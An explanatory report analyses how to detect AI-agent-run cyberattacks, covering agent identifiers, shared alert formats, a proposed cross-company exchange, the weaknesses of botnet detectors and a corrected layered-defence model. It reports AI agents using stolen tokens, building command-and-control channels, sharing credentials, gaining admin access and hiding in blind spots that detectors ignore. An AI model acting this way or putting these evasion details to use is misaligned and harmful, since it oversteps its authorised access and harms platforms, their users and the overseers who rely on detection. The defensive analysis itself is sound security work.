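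As of May 2026, there was no common system for identifying AI agents, though parts of one existed. Microsoft and Okta had identifiers for agents, and at least two open standards, OIDC-A and MCP-I, were competing. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth verified which organisation operated an agent but didn't distinguish between that organisation's agents. No widely used system could prove which model and code an agent was running.

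Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most agents running on attackers' own models won't identify themselves. They argue that identifiers would still help with hijacked or misused agents that carry one, and that a missing identifier would become a reason to look more closely.

A missing identifier is a stronger reason for suspicion when more harmless agents carry identifiers. Suppose that one agent session in 10,000 is malicious and that no malicious agent carries an identifier. If half of the harmless agents carry one, about 0.02% of the sessions without an identifier are malicious. The figure rises to 0.1% if 90% of harmless agents carry one, and to about 1% if 99% do. A missing identifier could therefore help to sort traffic but couldn't justify blocking it. The platform would also have to tell agents from people, which is difficult when an agent works through an ordinary browser.

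The reply is stronger where the model company's own network attaches the identifier and the agent can't remove it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face tokens through OpenAI's own browsing service. If that service had signed its requests, Hugging Face could have seen that an OpenAI agent was using a customer's token. The signature would have been lost in July, once the agents were sending requests through the Modal sandbox.

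Identifiers pose privacy risks because they could reveal which companies work together and who authorised an agent. A persistent number would also let services follow an agent from site to site. Keeping such data for later investigations may conflict with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more than they need. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would let an agent prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say these methods work but add complexity, and that few organisations use them yet.

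### A common alert format

The second proposal is to standardize the warnings that companies publish. Mittelsteadt and colleagues found that some reports listed attackers' techniques systematically while others scattered them through a narrative, and that few included specific indicators. A standard alert would name the exact model version, the harness, the degree of automation (with an agreed definition) and the affected platforms. Companies would publish it quickly, in forms that both people and software could read.

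In May 2026 this was only a recommendation. The proposal was for an industry body such as the Agentic AI Foundation or the Frontier Model Forum to write a first version, and for an established standards organisation to take over later. Anthropic's September report improved on earlier practice by including indicators of compromise for several groups, but it was no faster, and some of the activity it covers was about nine months old. Guru and colleagues also gave some of their findings to Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches, which is useful for studying trends but too slow to stop an attack.

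The company that catches an agent writes the alert, so the agent doesn't need to cooperate. But an attack has to be noticed before anyone can report it, and private models give companies fewer chances to notice. A target or a hosting platform could still issue an alert without naming the model.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues would give addresses and file hashes low priority because they expect agents to change them easily. They may prove right, but several attackers in recent cases kept the same address for weeks, so leaving out such details now would discard useful evidence. The privacy risk is smaller than for identifiers, although an alert that names a compromised account also exposes its innocent owner.

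### A cross-company exchange

The third proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would collect signals from model companies, cloud providers and others, search them for connected activity and warn those affected. Members might install sensors where requests enter their systems, or run a shared network of honeypots. Of the three proposals, only the exchange is designed to do the joint calculation described above, which combines weak signs from several companies.

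Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to two precedents for sharing data. Google launched the Global Signal Exchange in 2024 to share information on fraud. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the recipient. In the American electricity industry, a programme called CRISP collects network data from utilities in near real time and covers about 70% of the North American market. These examples show that competitors will share data on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that sharing would expose an agent, because a fraudulent web address is suspicious wherever it appears, while an upload to a storage account usually isn't.

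As of May 2026, the exchange had been proposed but not created. Its proposers recommended that the US Congress commission a plan and that a few companies run a pilot. They had not decided who would pay for it, or whether it should be one global body or a network of national ones.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that attacks from privately run open models would be hard to observe under any scheme. But an agent on a private model still has to use other people's services, and those services can report a suspicious session without knowing what is behind it. This works only if the services that agents use take part. The paper concentrates on model and cloud companies, but the July agents also used a package store, paste sites and a screenshot service. Small services like these may not have the staff or money to join.

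The exchange would also intrude most on privacy, since its data could include users' conversations with models and the models' reasoning. A break-in would expose many companies' customers at once and could show attackers what defenders can detect. Some forms of encryption allow joint analysis without pooling the raw data, but companies would still need assurance that sharing doesn't break competition or privacy law. If members acted automatically on each other's warnings, one false alarm could also lock an innocent person out of several services on the same day.

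## Arguments about where current detectors fail

Detectors for botnets and hijacked accounts rely on attackers behaving regularly, such as by returning to the same server or using many accounts at once. In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues argued that AI agents would behave less regularly and so be harder to detect. Several security companies disagree, saying that agents are noisy and that existing methods catch them. Nobody has published a trial of the detectors described earlier on an agent-run attack, so the best available check is to compare what each detector relies on with what investigators have found.

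### Similar machines

BotSniffer's group tests and BotMiner need several machines that behave alike, as some did in parts of the July 2026 attack. The agents ran the same control program on several Hugging Face servers, and OpenAI found that the copies took their commands from a single dataset. On OpenAI's own network, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through one package store. But BotSniffer looks for machines that scan or send spam together, not machines that exchange messages.

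OpenAI counted four compromised outside accounts on four services, so each service had only one and there was no group to find. A grouping detector such as BotMiner might also have missed the Hugging Face servers, because it ignores connections within a network and these servers were contacting their own company's platform.

### Repeated contact

Programs that agents leave running can be as regular as any bot. A program that checks for commands every five seconds makes 720 contacts an hour, which is more than enough to test for regularity. JADEPUFFER's scheduled task made 48 contacts a day.

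The agents' own use of accounts was less consistent. They kept using the Organization 1 account from 9 to 13 July, but in May they set up relays under two Hugging Face users' accounts in about an hour. If an agent uses an account only once, there is no series of contacts to analyse. A beacon detector might also filter out the five-second contacts, though this has not been tested. BAYWATCH filters out legitimate beacons, and a server that regularly contacts its own company's platform looks legitimate.

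### Stable destinations

Some of the agents' resources, including the Modal sandbox and the Organization 1 account, stayed in place for days, while others changed constantly. According to noze, the main command channel in July ran through a request-capture service, a site that creates temporary web addresses and records whatever is sent to them. The agents used more than a hundred of these addresses, each only once.

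A list of known bad addresses would have been out of date after each use. But if all the addresses shared the service's domain name, a network operator would have seen one steady destination with a good reputation. Similarly, in Sysdig's case of 10 May, the attacker's IP addresses changed within seconds while the stolen key stayed the same. These cases contradict the assumption for individual addresses but support it for accounts and keys, which only the platform can track. No one has measured how well a platform could detect agents by tracking accounts and keys.

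### Accounts acting in step

The 14 Hugging Face tokens are the closest thing in the July record to a set of hijacked accounts on one platform. One agent posted them for all the others to use. If many agents then used several of the accounts through the same relays, the accounts would have shared addresses, the pattern EvilCohort looks for. The published reports don't include how many of the 14 accounts the agents used or the addresses they used them from.

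SynchroTrap would not have reported the 14 accounts, because Facebook's minimum was 200. On the other services there was nothing to synchronise. Someone could test SynchroTrap on much smaller sets, but a larger share of the accounts in them would probably be harmless.

### A known sequence

Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's description of the attack on it as a "standard escalation shape", in which the agent explored the system, installed a small loader, set up command and control (C2) and moved on to other systems. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable person could have found them.

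BotHunter looks for particular events within a few minutes of each other, so events in a familiar order are not enough to trigger it. The agents got in by uploading datasets that Hugging Face's servers then processed, so the attack may not have included the usual scan from outside. The first command on a server came eleven and a half hours after the first disclosure of internal files, and BotHunter would have discarded the earlier evidence by then. The later download and C2 contact came close together and could have satisfied its rule if its sensors recognised both.

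Other steps were almost simultaneous. The security company Anzenna notes that the agent gained administrator access to two server clusters within one second. Rapid7, another security company, warns that many detection and response procedures assume some time between the stages of an attack. In July, the order of the steps was more predictable than the time between them, which ranged from a second to half a day.

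### Will agents vary too much to recognise?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that every infected machine in a botnet runs the same playbook, so one software patch or signature can stop them all. Shared code can also expose an operator. Analysts linked the espionage and sabotage programs Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame because parts of their code matched. An agent that writes new code and chooses new steps for each target would leave fewer such matches. A detector that learns from repetition would need longer to build a signature, and the signature would stop working sooner.

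Parts of this argument describe events that have already happened, while others are forecasts.

| Claim | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Malware can ask a model for commands or new code during an attack | Observed in LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's emergency response team reported in 2025, and in PROMPTFLUX |
| One group can use agents against many organisations at once | Observed in GTG-1002, with about 30 targets |
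| Agents' signatures will be harder to establish and shorter-lived | Forecast ("we expect") |
| Agents may stay below the thresholds of anomaly detectors | Possibility |
| Defenders will detect agent-run attacks less well than conventional ones | Forecast ("appears likely") |
| Thousands of tailored attacks at once could overwhelm defenders | Forecast |

The July attack partly supports the forecast about signatures. The agents repeatedly rebuilt their tools, so a signature for one version of a file might have missed the next. But they used the same encoding scheme and key throughout the campaign, which defenders could use once they had worked them out. According to noze, investigators found four times as many stolen secrets after reproducing the key as a simple search of the logs had found.

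There may also be less variety than the argument assumes, because hundreds of copies of one model share the same training and may well make similar choices. Wijk and colleagues describe agents with identical tasks forming teams with their own "exact duplicates". If one model becomes popular with attackers, its patterns of behaviour could recur across many unrelated attacks, much as a botnet's do. Laboratory results on recognising models by their wording suggest that such patterns exist, though they change with each new model and harness.

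Ballmer (2026), writing for the security company LimaCharlie in *Fingerprinting AI Attacks*, argues that speed thresholds set for either people or scripts will miss agents. According to Ballmer, people take minutes to explore a system and scripts take seconds, while agents fall in between because they pause to reason. Ballmer offers no test data, and the conclusion goes too far. A rule that flags anything faster than a person would also flag a fast agent, though it couldn't tell the agent from a script.

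### Many skilled attacks at once

The May argument also concerns the people who read alerts. Security teams cope with alerts partly by separating the few sophisticated attacks that need careful investigation from the many crude ones that don't. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this sorting to work less well if agents make sophisticated attacks common. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* also predicts alert fatigue and adds an economic reason. As models improve, each successful break-in costs less, so attackers can afford more attempts, while defenders must pay to examine every one.

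In the research that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, security teams reviewed 33% of their alerts. If the number of alerts doubled and teams still reviewed the same number, the share would fall to about 17%. Teams don't choose alerts at random, so the share of the most serious alerts reviewed would fall less, but only if the system ranked them correctly.

The July attack offers some evidence of this strain. Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, said that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". But Hugging Face also used a model to analyse that evidence in hours, so defenders' capacity can grow too. One company's response to one attack is weak evidence of what would happen if thirty companies needed the same specialists on the same day.

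MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) doubts that such attacks will be typical, arguing that "machine speed" describes a very small subset of cyberattacks and that most criminals can buy ready-made services that are cheaper and more effective than anything they would build with AI. That was a reasonable reading in September 2026, but the November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described above, concerned ready-made attack frameworks such as ARTEX. If agents are becoming ready-made tools too, criminals' preference for such tools may no longer be a reason to doubt that these attacks will be typical.

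### Noise, decoys and outcomes

Those who think existing methods will work note that the agents repeated finished work, sent malformed commands and failed most of the time. Blocking a program also works regardless of how well the model reasons. In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, the security consultancy TrustedSec argues that rate limits, account lockouts, logging and behavioural detection "still work at machine speed".

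Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) claims that agents are easier to catch than careful people. It argues that an agent is likely to touch a decoy because it tries every credential and storage folder it can reach, which takes little effort. Tracebit, which sells decoys, cites two practice attacks on the game company Riot Games that its decoys exposed, but doesn't say whether agents carried them out. In its own tests, agents took full control of the target in 20% of cases, but in only 3% when Tracebit had told them that decoys might be present. It doesn't report how many tests it ran.

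The second result is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents try everything, because if a warning changes what agents do, some of them can hold back. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that agents can't easily tell real credentials from decoys, but one attacking agent recognised 97% of honeypots when instructed to look for them. Decoys help in either case, because an agent that distrusts every credential makes less progress. The dispute is over whether defenders should expect decoys to trigger an alert or only to slow the agent down.

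Another reply to the adaptation argument is that an attacker can change methods more easily than aims. Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* argues that an agent may invent a new exploit but still has to find credentials, gain access and move data. Elastic recommends watching for four such outcomes:

- A program that processes data or web requests starts a command shell or a downloader.
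- Something collects credentials from files, settings or searches.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example from a new address.
- A recently created or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination.

These signs appear whether a person, a script or an agent is responsible, so a detector can use them without solving the much harder problem of identifying agents. Both companies sell this kind of detection, but the argument doesn't depend on their products.

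The approach covers stolen accounts less completely than break-ins. In July the agents found the accounts' credentials in public places, so no detector on the owners' machines could have caught the agents collecting them. The destination rule would also have worked poorly, because Hugging Face's servers exchanged commands and results with Hugging Face's own platform. The most useful remaining sign of a stolen account was a credential being used from a new place, but only the platform could detect that, and customers' legitimate agents produce the same sign.

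### Elastic's replay of the July attack

Elastic matched each stage of the attack to rules in its own product, then replayed the attack through Attack Discovery, a feature that uses a language model to combine scattered alerts into one summary of an attack. Because the replay used public descriptions and mock data, it shows how the feature presents an attack, but not whether Elastic's rules would have detected this one.

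A detector needs to be tested on data that its makers didn't write. Elastic knew how the whole attack unfolded when it prepared the mock data, so the data contained the events that Elastic expected to see. Real logs might have lacked some of those events, or recorded them in a form that the rules didn't match. For example, Hugging Face's investigators had to decode much of the agents' traffic before they could read it.

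The replay also gives no false-positive rate. Measuring one would require weeks of ordinary activity from a similar company, including harmless programs that download files and read credentials. Elastic doesn't say how many of the agents' actions its rules would have missed, either. It does describe the post as a practical checklist, not a one-to-one replay of Hugging Face's internal records, and it doesn't claim to cover everything the agents tried.

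For a real test, Elastic could set its rules and thresholds in advance, then run them on Hugging Face's original July logs and on logs from several uneventful weeks. This would show when the first correct alert came and how many false alerts came before and after it.

### Layered defence against many attackers

A detector that misses most attempts can still be useful if attackers need many attempts. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works this out mathematically. In the simplest version, an attack has to get past n defences in a single attempt. If each defence fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

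1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

If ten defences each fail independently 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting past all ten at least once. A defender needs only 25 such defences to keep that chance at 0.1% against a million attempts.

A harder version lets attackers learn. Once an attacker has broken a defence, it stays broken for that attacker. Breaking all n defences takes on average k = n(1 − p)/p failed attempts, and the defender has a chance d of detecting and removing the attacker at each one. For A attackers, Lohn gives the probability that at least one gets through undetected as

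1 − (1 − (1 − d)ᵏ)ᴬ.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, and p and d are both 5%. This makes k 285 and the probability about 4%. Doubling the number of attackers raises the probability to about 9%, while doubling the detection rate lowers it to about one in 100 million. Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on this result to argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success.

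The figures are too favourable to the defender, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky and need far fewer, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones are those most likely to succeed. If luck varies as the model's own assumptions imply, an attacker gets past one defence undetected with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

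In the example this is about 51%. An attacker then gets past all 15 defences about once in 22,000 tries, so the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is 99%. Lohn's general conclusion still holds after the correction. Increasing the defences from 15 to 22 would bring that chance back to about 4%, and raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% would reduce it to about 1%.

Lohn calls the models simplifications, and the July attack gives reason to doubt two of their assumptions. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, for fear that defenders are listening, but the July agents posted credentials and methods for hundreds of others. Lohn also assumes that a defender who finds an attacker repairs everything the attacker broke, but after OpenAI rebuilt its package store, agents used it as a message board again. A third simplification understates what defenders can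 do, because it ignores that one repair can stop many attackers at once.

Lohn also argues that if attackers and defenders both become ten times as fast, the chance that a single attack gets past every defence stays the same, although attackers can make more attempts in the same period. Defenders can slow some actions down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones.

### Shared blind spots

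Repeated attempts give a detector more chances to catch an agent, but it can still miss all of them. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts and a detector has a 5% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With a 10% chance per attempt, it is 88%.

If half of all agents work through a service the detector ignores, and it catches the other half at 10% per attempt, the average is still 5%, but the chance of catching an agent within 20 attempts falls to 44%. More attempts can raise that to at most 50%, because the detector never catches agents using the ignored service. With independent attempts at 5% each, a hundred attempts would give a 99% chance.

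Adding more detectors doesn't help if they all ignore the same service. This is a realistic worry because BotMiner skipped the most popular websites and reputation-based tools trust them. In Lohn's model, agents in a shared blind spot would have no chance of being detected at any of the 15 defences, so all of them would eventually get through.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July, when its agents used one package store to communicate, reach the internet and gain further access, so a single weak component undermined several protections. The company now wants several independent controls for each security goal, and it wants to account for the risk that agents attack the controls themselves. On 19 July, its agents gained access to authentication tokens for one such control, the service that manages identities and permissions in its cloud.

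### Four ways to fail

Calling a detector inadequate can hide where a defence failed. The attack on Hugging Face involved four different problems, and a better detector would fix only some of them.

The agents used the Organization 1 account for four days, and OpenAI's report mentions no warning from that service. Better detection on the platform could help, though any rule for new logins produces false alarms.

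At other times defenders had the evidence but didn't connect it. OpenAI read about the attack on Hugging Face on 17 July and received an alert about its own agents on 19 July, but at first it didn't link the two. The SANS Institute describes the same problem on a smaller scale, with probes that each looked too minor to escalate. *The Adversarial Discount*, an economic model from 2026, suggests that connecting such evidence would also deter attackers. An attack that touches many systems leaves more signals, so a defender who can combine them pushes attackers towards simpler and less damaging attacks, unless the target is so valuable that they accept the exposure. The model assumes that attackers weigh costs against gains, which may not describe agents trying to finish a test.

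Failure to escalate is the best documented of the four. OpenAI's responders understood much of what they saw on 27 June but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are separate faults. Accounts of Hugging Face's response differ. According to noze, its systems produced signals but never connected them. Anzenna and Tech Trenches write that its AI tools connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. The second account is more convincing, because Anzenna quotes Hugging Face's own phrase, "a coherent attack signal", and the company's first disclosure also credits the correlation of signals. Hugging Face has since changed how it pages responders, which would make little sense if the detector had been the main problem.

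Ignoring alerts has the same effect as using a weaker detector. If a system detects 10% of attempts but responders act on only half of its alerts, only 5% of attempts get a response. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of stopping the agent falls from 88% to 64%.

Of the detection failures in July, the failure to tell an agent from a person did the least harm, because Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild servers without knowing what had used them. It soon recognised that an agent was responsible, but couldn't tell from this whose agent it was. The failure is a bigger problem for researchers counting agent-run attacks, because an unrecognised agent is counted as a person or a script.
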